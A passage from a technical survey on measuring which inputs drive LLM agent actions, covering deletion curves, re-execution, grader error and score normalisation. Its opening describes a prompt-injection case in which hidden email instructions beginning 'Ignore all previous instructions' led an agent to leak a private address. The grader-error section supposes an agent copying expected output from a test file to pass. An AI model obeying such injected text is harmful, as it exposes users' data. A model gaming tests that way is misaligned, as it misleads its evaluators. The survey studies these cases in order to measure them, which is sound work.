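The score therefore compares the sentence alone with the context without it, combining one insertion step and one deletion step. In one case, an email contained hidden instructions and the agent leaked a private address. The sentence beginning "Ignore all previous instructions" received the highest score in the email.

This method requires someone to choose which action to examine. Liu and colleagues add that repeated perturbation takes more computation as the trajectory gets longer and the number of actions grows. An action's likelihood also depends on its exact wording. Qian and colleagues suggest that a tester interested in the agent's intent could use embedding similarity instead of likelihood, but they did not test this.

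The evidence for the method is limited. In 94% of tests on eight hand-built cases with Llama 3.1 70B, its top-ranked sentence was one that all five annotators had marked, compared with 81% for scores based on the drop alone. The annotators marked the sentences they thought most likely to have caused the action, so the result measures agreement with human readers, not whether removing those sentences would have changed what the agent did.

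## Downstream task success

Task success measures each trajectory against a goal, while edit distance, embeddings and likelihood compare the two trajectories with each other. The tester runs the agent with and without a given input and compares how often it completes the task.

### The difference in expected success

Let *U*(*τ*) be a score for how well a trajectory *τ* completes the task. With *x* as the intact input and *x*′ as the input after the removal, the divergence is

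$$D_{\text{succ}} = \mathbb{E}[U(\tau)\mid x]-\mathbb{E}[U(\tau)\mid x'].$$

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) surveys methods for measuring what each part of an agent's run costs and achieves. Its definition of an event's contribution is almost identical to the one above: *U* for the actual run minus *U* for the run with that event neutralised. It compares two single runs, while the version above uses averages because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time on the same input.

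The simplest score is 1 if the run passes a check and 0 if it doesn't. If an agent books the right flight in 9 of 10 runs on the full prompt and in 4 of 10 after the removal, the divergence is 0.5. A negative value means the agent did better without the input.

A partial-credit score measures how much of the task the agent completed. An agent that issues seven of eight refunds correctly gets 0.875 instead of 0, so the deletion curve falls or rises in smaller steps. The tester has to decide how much each part of the task counts toward the score.

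In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, the usual score is the return, the sum of all rewards *r*ₜ in a run:

$$U(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t.$$

The factor *γ* is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for reaching the door and loses 0.1 points per step, with *γ* = 1. It needs 20 steps with all its cameras and 50 steps with one camera masked. The return falls from 8 to 5, a divergence of 3, while the binary divergence is 0 because the robot arrives both times. Returns depend on the reward's units, so the tester can't average them across tasks without rescaling.

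### The flight booking

If success means booking A12, this measure gives the same values as exact match on the flight booked, which are 0, 1, 1 along method A's deletion curve and 0, 0, 1 along method B's. The areas under the curves are 0.75 and 0.25, so task success ranks method A higher, whereas edit distance on whole actions ranked B higher.

A stricter check could also require the confirmation, which the agent no longer sends without *u*₁.

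| What counts as success | *D*(−*u*₁) | *D*(−*u*₂) | *D*(−both) | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right flight | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Right flight and confirmation, all or nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half credit for each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for the flight, 0.2 for the confirmation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

A tester who measures success therefore still has to decide which changes matter, but makes that decision when writing the check.

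### One re-execution, step by step

Suppose a refund agent read a policy document at step 12 and the tester wants to know whether the document affected the outcome. The first eleven steps came before the agent read it, so they can stay as they were. The tester then does the following:

1. Restore the environment to its state when the document arrived.
2. Remove the document from what the agent reads, and leave the rest of the history in place.
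3. Let the same agent, with the same settings, continue until it finishes or reaches its step limit.
4. Grade the result.
5. Restore the same state again, leave the document in, and let the agent continue from there as a control.

The tester repeats both continuations several times and subtracts the average score without the document from the average score with it. If the removed input was in the prompt from the beginning, there is no earlier history to keep, so both sets of runs start from scratch.

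*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents an environment that makes task success fairly easy to measure. It simulates the back office of an online shop, with refunds, stock and e-mails. To restore a state, the software repeats every recorded action from the start and checks that each observation matches the original byte for byte. At the end, a program grades the result without a language model, comparing refunds to the cent, along with cancellations, stock movements and required e-mails.

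Restoring a state is harder when the environment has its own randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using a fixed program in place of a language model and an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states and continued from each copy. The continuation differed from the live run for 9 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and for 20 states when it was 20%, although the saved data were identical. The snapshot had left out the position of the random number generator. Once they saved that too, every continuation matched.

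Five copies of the same snapshot always matched, so comparing copies would not have revealed the error. The tester has to compare a restored run with the live one. The final grade was the same in every condition because the program retried failed tools. A success measure would have missed the mismatch, while edit distance would have counted the retries as change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such mismatches affect a language model's decisions.

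The agent's history can also be inconsistent with the environment. If a tester deletes a mistaken refund from the history but the money has already left the account, the agent continues with a false record. To measure the full effect of the refund, the tester has to restart the run from a point before the agent issued it. This isn't always possible because, as Liu and Li point out, some actions are irreversible and outside services change between runs.

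### Deleting a document or an action

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied a search agent that used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and at most four searches to answer questions that usually require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They deleted the documents the agent had read from its history, one at a time, and re-ran the rest of the trajectory at temperature 0 after each deletion. This gave 23,322 comparisons on a sample of 1,000 questions.

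Answers were scored by F1, which gives partial credit for word overlap with the correct answer. The median change was 0. The mean was −0.02, so answers were slightly better on average without the deleted document. The standard deviation was 0.41, so many deletions changed the score a lot, but in both directions. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the agent ran once per deletion and temperature 0 doesn't remove all randomness.

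One of their examples shows what re-execution can detect. The agent was asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent used her name in its next search and found the party. Without the first passage, it would not have had her name to search for. Re-scoring the final answer would have missed this dependence, because the results of the second search would still be in the context.

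*TrajEvolve* (2026) uses a test that needs less compute on household tasks in a text-based simulator. It removes one action from a successful run and replays the remaining recorded actions without querying the agent again. The action is "necessary" if the task fails and "redundant" if it still succeeds. In a run where the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table, removing the walk to the countertop made it impossible to take, clean or place the knife. Four other actions were redundant.

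This shows which actions the recorded plan needed. An agent that can make new decisions might have found another knife, so an action can be necessary for the plan even if the agent could have succeeded without it.

### Redrawing or correcting a step

A tester can have the agent redo a step instead of deleting it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps all actions before a chosen step, samples a new action at that step from the same model, and runs the rest of the trajectory many times. If the outcome often changes, the decision at that step probably mattered.

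Redrawing an irrelevant early step also redraws the later step that actually caused the failure, so the early step appears to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which the confidence interval for the effect of redrawing excludes zero. After that step, the agent can no longer avoid the failure.

This rule selects one step, but a run may fail only when two steps both go wrong. Shah tested this case on an artificial model. His figures imply that each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Redrawing both lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.3² = 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the first step's measured effect is also 0.91. The second step's is 0.70, and the two add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect. Shapley values, which average a step's effect over all combinations of the other steps, should give each step 0.455.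 Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. He checks his methods only on artificial models, where the correct answer is known.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) look for corrections that make a failed run succeed. A language model reads the failed run and proposes three small changes to each step. A step counts as responsible for the failure if at least one of its changes makes the run succeed. They repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four sets of tasks.

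Only the 201 repairs on programming tasks come from re-execution. The other 354, on maths and web search, rely on predicted outcomes. The definition of responsibility is also generous, because a change to the last step can supply the correct answer and rescue the run even if the mistake happened much earlier. The result shows where someone could have fixed the run, which may not be where it went wrong.

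In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) correct only false factual claims. They ran a scientific agent on 346 questions about proteins and studied the 141 runs that failed. A second agent checked the claims in each run against the literature and the web. A third replaced selected false claims with corrected ones, and the original agent continued from that point. The final answer became correct in 65 of the 141 runs (46.1%). Corrections worked less often when the agent had a fact wrong (36.1%) than when it had found the right evidence but connected it wrongly to the answer (48.5%).

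If the first correction failed, the procedure tried correcting other claims until one worked or it used up its budget. Repeated tries make a run more likely to succeed by luck. An agent with a 20% chance of succeeding on any retry has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, even if the corrections do nothing. Feng and colleagues report no matching series of retries without corrections, so it is unclear how many of the 65 successes came from the corrections.

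Canale and Soulis include such a control. They gave 13 language models the records of 62 failed runs and asked each model to replace one action. The original agent then continued five times from the new action and five times from its own old one, and they subtracted the second success rate from the first. Grok 4.7 had the largest gain, 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between the 13 models were too small to establish a ranking. When they picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, the agent succeeded in 27.7% of continuations, which a study without this control would count as repairs.

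The control has to start from the same step as the correction. In one run of 44 steps, the agent failed because its e-mail to a customer was missing or incomplete. Seven of the models rewrote the e-mail at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five with its own e-mail. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed in all five continuations, compared with three successes in five with its own refund. The effect of the changed refund is −60 percentage points, but it would have been −20 if measured against the control from step 43.

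### Labels in place of a divergence

Some benchmarks label the part of each trajectory that explains an action and check whether an attribution ranks that part first. This takes far less computation than re-execution, but it assumes that the labels are right.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, labelled 1,351 agent trajectories and tested a leave-one-out method, which scores each component, such as a message or a tool call with its result, by the length-averaged drop in the action's log-probability without it. The method ranked the labelled component first in 53.7% of cases. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.713. (This score is 1 if the labelled component comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, averaged over all cases.)

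The average hides a large difference between near and distant causes:

| Action to explain | Labelled component directly before the action | Labelled component further back |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the user's task | 100% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe action | 85.2% | 36.8% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 94.6% | 44.6% |

The combined figures are 92% for components directly before the action and 30% for the rest. The 100% means little because those cases had only two components to choose from. The figures for distant components may be low partly because the information was copied from later messages that repeat it.

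They may also reflect errors in the labels. Chen and colleagues say that people reviewed the annotations, but the validation procedure they describe uses a language model to review the labels and repair those that fail. They also acknowledge that some trajectories have other plausible explanations.

Liu and colleagues used human reviewers for their set of 1,396 questions about agents' actions, and the two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the cases they both checked. Leave-one-out ranked the labelled source first in 32% to 45% of cases, depending on which of three small models computed the probabilities. None of these models had produced the actions, so the method may do better with access to the original agent.

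High agreement between reviewers shows that people read the record the same way. It doesn't show that the agent would have acted differently without the labelled part. Canale and Soulis compared the two standards by ranking 13 models twice, once by actual repairs and once by how often each model agreed with the step most of the other models chose, which stood in for a label. The rank correlation was only 0.43, and GPT-6 Astra came first for agreement but eighth for repairs. Human labels might match the outcomes better than these model-generated ones.

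### What success misses

A success score doesn't change if the agent reaches the same goal by another route, which is useful if the tester only cares about the result. But an instruction such as "ask before spending money" may change how the agent works on every task without changing how often it succeeds, and the deletion curve would then give it no importance. The reasoning can also get worse while the answer stays right. Feng and colleagues found that scientific agents often reached correct conclusions through flawed reasoning.

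A deletion curve can also give an attribution no credit for finding one of two redundant inputs. Suppose a prompt has four parts, two of which contain the same flight number, and either copy is enough for the agent to succeed. If an attribution ranks both copies first, the deletion curve is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and its area is 0.625. If it ranks one copy first and the other last, the area is only 0.125, the same as for an attribution that ranks both last. An insertion curve gives credit for finding one copy, because restoring that copy is enough for the agent to succeed.

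*TrajEvolve* reduces this problem by leaving out the actions it has already found redundant when it tests the next one. If two actions do the same job, it labels the first one it tests redundant and the second necessary, so the labels depend on the order of testing.

The measure also needs tasks that the agent sometimes fails after a removal. The curve stays at 0 if the agent succeeds whatever the tester removes, or if it never succeeds even with the full input. Canale and Soulis had difficulty finding suitable cases as agents improved. They ran a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, 210 times on 70 tasks and found only three tasks that it failed consistently. When they restarted those runs, the agent succeeded in at least 60% of continuations, so none of the three could serve as a reliable failure. Deletion tests on successful runs instead need tasks that the agent nearly always solves with the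 full input. A later section calculates how many runs are needed to measure a drop from that success rate.

If the agent always fails on the original input, removing part of the prompt can't lower its success rate. Removing a misleading sentence may raise it, which gives a divergence of −1. As the tester removes more of the prompt, the agent eventually loses information it needs and fails again, so the divergence curve returns to 0. Reversing the sign doesn't solve this, because the curve still starts and ends at 0. To explain a failure, the tester should therefore measure the particular mistake, such as "the agent booked A21", instead of failure in general. An agent that books no flight then counts as having changed its behaviour.

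### Grader error

All of this assumes that the check gives the right verdict. Let *p* and *p*′ be the true success rates before and after a removal. Suppose the grader rejects a correct result with probability *α* and accepts a wrong one with probability *β*. The measured success rate on the intact input is *p*(1 − *α*) + (1 − *p*)*β*, and the measured divergence is

$$\hat D_{\text{succ}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,(p-p').$$

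With *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.1, a true drop of 0.50 appears as 0.35. This makes effects harder to detect, but it shrinks every point on the curve by the same factor and doesn't change which attribution ranks higher.

The ranking can change if the error rates depend on what the tester removes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes this kind of grader error in a widely used set of 500 real software bugs, where automatic tests decide whether an agent's fix works. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working fixes. The audit left out the problems that o3 solved consistently, so these shares don't apply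 to the whole set. Even if all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty.

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 90% of runs. The tester then removes a sentence that names a function. The agent still fixes the bug in 90% of runs, but half of its working fixes now use another name, and the tests reject them. The measured success rate falls to 45%, although the true divergence in success rate is 0. A success measure should avoid counting such differences in wording as failures.

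OpenAI also found that models may have seen the problems and their solutions during training. A model that has memorized the solution can succeed without a sentence that a new reader would need, so the deletion test would underestimate that sentence's importance. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

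Graders can also accept results that they should reject. For example, an agent may find the expected output in a test file and copy it. Suppose that in ten runs on the intact input, the agent solves the task six times, cheats twice and fails twice. After a removal, it solves the task three times, cheats five times and fails twice. The divergence is 0 if cheating counts as success, 0.30 if it counts as failure, and 6/8 − 3/5 = 0.15 if the tester discards the runs with cheating. The tester should choose one of these rules before running the test and read at least some of the successful trajectories, because the final grade doesn't show which runs involved cheating.

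## How scale and saturation alter the area under the curve

The area under a deletion curve is a sum of measured values. Two measures that rank perturbations in the same order by how much they changed the output can therefore still give different results for which attribution is more faithful. This matters most for likelihood, because the tester can report the same re-scored output as a log-probability, a probability or an average per token.

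### The same perturbations on different scales

Two attribution methods, again called A and B, rank the three units of another prompt differently. The tester deletes the units in each order and records the drop in the original output's log-probability. Over steps 0 to 3, the drop is 0, 3, 4 and 10 nats for method A and 0, 1, 8 and 10 nats for method B. Without the division by *K*, which is the same for both, the areas are 12 and 14, so B scores higher.

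The tester then converts each drop Δ into 1 − e^(−Δ), the share of the original probability that the deletion removed. A larger drop always gives a larger share, so the order of the perturbations stays the same. The areas are now 2.43 and 2.13, and A scores better.

| Measure | Method A | Method B | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in log-probability | 0, 3, 4, 10 | 0, 1, 8, 10 | 12 | 14 |
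| Lost probability | 0, 0.95, 0.98, 1.00 | 0, 0.63, 1.00, 1.00 | 2.43 | 2.13 |
| Lost probability per token, 40 tokens | 0, 0.07, 0.10, 0.22 | 0, 0.02, 0.18, 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Method A leads by 2 nats after the first deletion, and method B leads by 4 nats after the second. Measured as lost probability, A's lead is 0.32 and B's is only 0.02, because both methods have removed nearly all of the probability by the second deletion.

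The last row uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives 1 − e^(−Δ/*T*) for an output of *T* tokens and puts B ahead again. With these drops, A is ahead for outputs of up to five tokens and B for longer ones.

A tester can check whether a result depends on the scale by sorting each method's values from smallest to largest and comparing them place by place. If one method's values are at least as high in every place, that method ranks higher under every increasing conversion. After step 0, A's smallest value is higher than B's (3 against 1), but B's middle value is higher than A's (8 against 4), so the ranking depends on the conversion.

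The choice of scale affects which ranking is best less than it affects how mediocre rankings compare. Suppose deleting three units lowers the log-probability by 6, 3 and 1 nats, regardless of which others are already missing. Deleting them in the order 6, 3, 1 gives the largest area on both scales, 20 in nats and 2.50 in lost probability. But the two scales disagree about the orders 3, 1, 6 and 1, 6, 3: their areas are 12 and 13 in nats, but 2.43 and 2.13 in lost probability. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) proves the general result that ranking inputs by contribution maximises the area on either scale if the output is an increasing function of a sum of separate contributions, as in logistic regression.

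This no longer holds if the inputs' effects overlap. In one of Hama and colleagues' constructions, three units change the output by 3, 2 and 1 on their own, but the first two together change it by less than 5. If the overlap is 1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Deleting the units in that order gives an area of 8.75, while swapping the last two gives 9.25, so ranking units by their correct Shapley values can score worse than another ranking.

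The choice of scale doesn't always change which attribution method performs best. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compares fractional changes in an image classifier's probabilities with fractional changes in its logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. The attribution methods performed consistently across the two. However, as *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) points out, the probability of one class also depends on the logits of all the others, so probabilities and logits can rank perturbations differently.

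### Early saturation and late growth

A measure saturates when it approaches its maximum and further damage barely increases it. If it reaches the maximum at the first deletion, every later point has the same value and the area depends only on the attribution's first choice. If every possible first choice has this effect, as with exact match on long outputs, all attributions get the same area.

Partial saturation also brings the areas for good and bad rankings closer together. With contributions of 6, 3 and 1 nats, the best order has twice the area of the worst when measured in log-probability (20 against 10), but only 18% more when measured in lost probability (2.50 against 2.11).

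*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a similar problem in choosing the most informative crop of an image. Several crops had probabilities very close to the maximum, so the researchers switched to the log-odds. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 differ by only 0.0009, but their log-odds differ by 2.3.

An unbounded measure has the opposite problem, because the last steps can determine the result. Suppose a prompt has ten units, and deleting the one that contains the flight number lowers the log-probability of the original booking by 5 nats. An attribution that ranks this unit first scores 5 at each of steps 1 to 9, for a total of 45. Another attribution ranks it fifth, so it scores 0 at steps 1 to 4 and 5 at steps 5 to 8. At step 9 it removes the description of the booking tool, and the drop rises to 40. Its total is 60, so it wins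 because of a single step at which nine of the ten units are missing. If the measure is lost probability instead, the totals are 8.9 and 5.0, and the first attribution wins.

*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) documents a small effect of this kind. It compares image attributions that give between 6% and 50% of pixels a score of exactly zero. Once all the other pixels had been deleted, the order in which these were deleted depended on how the software broke ties. Two attributions had the same average effect after 10% of pixels were deleted and differed only at 80% (2.997 against 2.972) and 90% (4.382 against 4.298), so those two steps accounted for the whole difference in area.

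Large late values also make it less reliable to estimate the area from a random sample of steps, which a tester might do to save computation. Møller and colleagues show that the possible error grows with the spread of values along the curve.

### Averages over many inputs

Testers usually average the area over many inputs, which gives more weight to inputs with a large range. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.2 nats on each of nine short answers and trails it by 4 nats on one long report. B then has the better average by 0.22 nats. If full deletion changes the score by 2 nats on each short answer and 100 nats on the report, dividing each area by its input's range puts A ahead by 0.086 on average.

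The result also depends on which inputs the tester includes. *endoExplain* (2026) tested five kinds of heat map on a classifier for colonoscopy images. On 172 images with high classifier scores, deleting the highlighted region lowered the logit by an average of 0.518 to 1.687, depending on the kind of map. On the full set of 1,000 images, only one kind still lowered the logit on average, by 0.321. Deleting random regions lowered it more than any of the maps did, by 1.906 on the high-scoring images and 0.562 on the full set. An average drop in the logit is therefore weak evidence that a heat map is faithful unless the test includes a random control.

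Reporting the share of inputs on which each method wins limits the influence of a few large values, but it also treats a lead of 0.001 nats the same as a lead of 10 nats.

### Scaling between the endpoints

The most common remedy divides each value by the divergence after everything has been removed:

$$\tilde D_k=\frac{D_k}{D_K}.$$

Every curve then runs from 0 to 1, whatever the units. This gives inputs with different ranges more equal weight in an average, but it doesn't change the ranking on a single input or remove the saturation. In the first example, the scaled areas (now divided by *K*) are 0.40 and 0.47 in log-probability and 0.81 and 0.71 in lost probability.

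Dividing by *D*_K also hides how much the inputs mattered. The scaled curve starts at 0 and ends at 1 whether a document barely affects the answer or determines it. If the model can answer almost as well without the document, *D*_K may be 0.02 nats, and a value of 0.1 nats halfway along the curve is scaled to 5. Such an input can dominate the average that the scaling was supposed to balance.

Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents division by zero, as *FRInGe* (2026) does for a related ratio that measures the numerical error of an attribution. The constant barely changes the ratio if *D*_K is small but still much larger than the constant. The tester can also exclude inputs whose *D*_K is below a minimum, but should then report how many were excluded, because the average no longer covers cases where the model hardly used its input.

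*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* instead divides the remaining score by the score on the intact input. This preserves the size of the total drop, but the area can fall outside 0 to 1 because intermediate scores can exceed the original or become negative. For logits, the ratio also depends on an arbitrary offset. Adding 8 to the logits of all classes leaves every probability unchanged but turns a fall from 2 to 1 into a fall from 10 to 9, so the remaining share rises from 50% to 90%.

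Hama and colleagues avoid division altogether. They work with regression models, where the outputs at the two endpoints may be nearly equal even though the output changes a lot in between. Their criterion subtracts the area under a straight line between the endpoints, which for a deletion curve gives

$$A_{\text{line}}=A_{\text{del}}-\frac{D_K}{2}.$$

If the contributions add up, a random order scores 0 on average, but this is no longer true when the measure saturates. For example, with contributions of 6, 3 and 1 nats, a random order averages 0 and the best order scores 1.67. When the same effects are measured as lost probability, which saturates, a random order averages 0.28 and the best order scores 0.33, so a tester who treats 0 as the level of chance would mistake random rankings for good ones. The criterion also keeps the original units, so inputs with large ranges still dominate an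 average.

### Forcing the curve to be monotone

Deleting another unit can restore the original output, which lowers the curve. For example, removing one of two contradictory instructions may change an agent's plan, and removing the other may change it back. Some testers replace each point with the highest value so far, so the curve never falls.

Yuan and colleagues combine this step with endpoint scaling. They keep the model's response fixed, blur image regions and replace words of the question with padding. The tokens are divided into at most 20 groups by attributed importance, so a curve takes at most 21 passes through the model. After each step, they compute the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. With *D*ⱼ as the loss of this value, their deletion curve is equivalent to

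$$\hat D_k=\max_{j\le k}\frac{D_j}{D_K},$$

with values outside 0 to 1 clipped. They plot the remaining share, 1 − *D̂*ₖ, so a low deletion area is good in their results.

They used this test on their attribution method, VTRACE. The main experiment compared it with seven earlier methods on six sets of visual reasoning questions. When the ranking included both image and text tokens, VTRACE had an average deletion area of 0.182, 18.0% lower than the best earlier result, and an average insertion area of 0.614, 7.1% higher. When the ranking included only image tokens, the improvements were 9.3% and 6.8%. VTRACE led on all six sets, so the forced monotone shape is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. However, the areas don't show how often the original curves reversed.

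The correction, which replaces each value with the highest so far, can raise an attribution's score for a temporary change. If the divergences are 0, 4, 1, 2 and 10, the scaled curve is 0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and its area is 0.30. The corrected curve is 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, and its area is 0.43, even though the second deletion undid most of the first one's effect. The correction also turns negative values into 0. This would hide changes like one reported in *endoExplain*, where one kind of heat map changed the logit by an average of 0.192 in the wrong direction.

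If the tester regenerates outputs, the correction also accumulates noise. Suppose 20 deletions have no effect, but each measured value has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 20 values then averages about 0.09. Yuan and colleagues avoid this error by re-scoring a fixed response.

They also report Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which penalises an attribution if its share of the total attribution differs from the share of the response lost at each step. The response scale affects this score even if the ranking is perfect. Suppose an attribution correctly assigns 6, 3 and 1 nats to three units, giving the first unit 60% of the total. Deleting that unit causes 60% of the full drop in log-probability, so there is no penalty on that scale. But it causes 99.8% of the full loss in probability, so on that scale the correct attribution has a mismatch of 0.40.

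### Normalised AOPC

Endpoint scaling can't account for how a model distributes its reliance across inputs. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two linear models that each take a weighted sum of four inputs. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Both outputs fall from 1 to 0 when all inputs are deleted. With a perfect attribution, the average drop from the original output over the four deletions is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second score is higher only because that model relies mainly on one input.

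The average drop is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Edin and colleagues compare it with the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion could reach for the same model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

A perfect attribution now scores 1 on both linear models. The limits also differ widely between real models. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second.

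Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare unnormalised scores across models. To see how much normalisation might change the conclusions, they ranked publicly available text classifiers and attribution methods with and without it. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two rankings. The "first" columns show results when the most important words are deleted first, and the "last" columns when they are deleted last.

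| Texts | Models, first | Models, last | Methods, first | Methods, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.25 means that only about 62% of pairs kept their order. Normalisation therefore affects comparisons between models much more than comparisons between attribution methods on one model. On a single input it can't change the order of the methods, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number. Small changes appear in averages because normalisation gives each input a different weight.

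Finding the limits takes many runs. Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up orders one deletion at a time and keeps only the best *B* at each stage. With *N* inputs, this takes about *BN*² runs. Keeping five orders was enough on most data sets, but they had to keep 1,000 on AG-News. For an agent with 20 input units, keeping five would take about 2,000 runs, or about 850 million tokens at the average of 426,000 per run in the coding experiments described earlier. If there are few units, the tester can measure every subset once and calculate both limits exactly, since the result depends only on which units are missing. With ten units, this takes 1,024 runs, even though there are 3.6 million possible orders.

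By design, normalised AOPC does not show whether a model relies on one input or many, which may be useful to know. Its denominator can also be very small. With exact match on long outputs, every order of perturbing the inputs gives the same AOPC, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0.

### Cutting the curve and reporting single steps

Long inputs often contain many units that the model doesn't use. Edin and colleagues suggest that steps without effect dilute the differences between rankings. One remedy is to stop after the first *m* of the *K* deletions:

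$$A_m=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{D_{k-1}+D_k}{2}.$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measure the area under the curve only up to 20% of the tokens. For DistilBART's summaries of news articles, their C-LIME method had an area of 14.7, compared with 10.7 for PartitionSHAP, an algorithm from the SHAP library. C-LIME's curve was higher for at least the first 10% of tokens, but the curves crossed later. So the size of the lead depends on the cut-off, and a tester who chooses the cut-off after seeing the curves can favour either method.

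Cutting the curve off early keeps the test closer to realistic inputs, but it can miss evidence that appears several times. If five of twenty sentences contain the same flight number, deleting four of those five (20% of all the sentences) may have no effect, even if the attribution ranks all five first. A 20% cutoff also makes little sense for a prompt with four units, because 20% is less than one unit.

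Reporting the values at fixed steps shows where the area comes from. In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, these values showed that the difference arose only at 80% and 90%. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) reports both areas along with the insertion score with half of the image restored and the highest score at any step. It emphasises the highest score for some tests of whether an attribution can repair a wrong answer. The highest score suits a search for a subset that works, but a single lucky step can produce it, and it doesn't show how much of the image the model needed.

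The best attribution can also differ from step to step. Møller and colleagues prove that if the best subset of each size includes the best subset of the next smaller size, the ranking with the best area contains the best subset of every size. A prompt can easily violate this condition. The best single sentence to keep may be a rough summary of the trip, while the best pair may be two precise sentences that give the date and the flight number. A ranking that puts the summary first cannot have the two precise sentences as its top two. A tester who needs a two-sentence explanation should therefore compare attributions at the two-sentence step, and choose that step before looking at the curves.

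## How the choice of measure changes which attributions look faithful

Four of the five families of measure now have results for the flight booking. The result for the fifth, semantic similarity, would depend on the encoder. Method A gives the top rank to *u*₂, which determines the flight, and method B gives it to *u*₁, which determines the choice of tools.

| Measure | Area for A | Area for B | Higher score |
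|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, whole trajectory | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |
| Edit distance, whole actions | 0.31 | 0.44 | B |
| Drop in log-probability, firm switch to other tools | 4.86 | 6.81 | B |
| Drop in log-probability, no preference between tools | 3.26 | 1.98 | A |
| Task success, right flight | 0.75 | 0.25 | A |

The two attributions do not change from row to row, and only *u*₂ ever decides which flight the agent books. A tester who reports a single row could still conclude that either method is more faithful, or that neither is, depending on the row.

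An invented example can't show how often this happens with real models. Experiments on real models can change the explanation target, which produces new attributions, or the evaluation measure, which produces new scores for existing attributions. Some studies change both at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a difference.

### Changing the explanation target

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared six explanation targets in the ACL 2025 conference version of their paper. DistilBART (306 million parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct summarised news articles from XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail. Flan-T5-Large (770 million) and Llama-3 answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD data set. The first target was the average log-probability of the original output's tokens. The other five, which compared texts, were cosine similarity, BERTScore, BARTScore,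 the SHAP library's summariser score and two-way entailment.

One of their attribution methods, C-LIME, shows where the target enters the calculation. It removes a few units of the input at a time and runs the model on each shortened version. For version *i*, let *z*⁽ⁱ⁾ be a list with a 1 for each unit that remains and a 0 for each missing one, and let *S*⁽ⁱ⁾ be the value of the target. C-LIME finds the weights *w* that minimise

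$$\sum_i \pi_i\left(S^{(i)}-w\cdot z^{(i)}\right)^2,$$

where *π*ᵢ sets how much each version counts. The weight of a unit is its attribution score. A second method, L-SHAP, averages the effect of removing a unit over several combinations of its neighbours. In both methods, a new target changes only the values of *S*.

The comparison with log-probability used DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, with 1,000 examples each. The table shows how well attributions of the same output agreed when the target changed. The first two numeric columns are Spearman rank correlations, and the last is the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores.

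| Task and method | Two text-based targets | Log-probability and a text-based target | The same pairs, cosine similarity |
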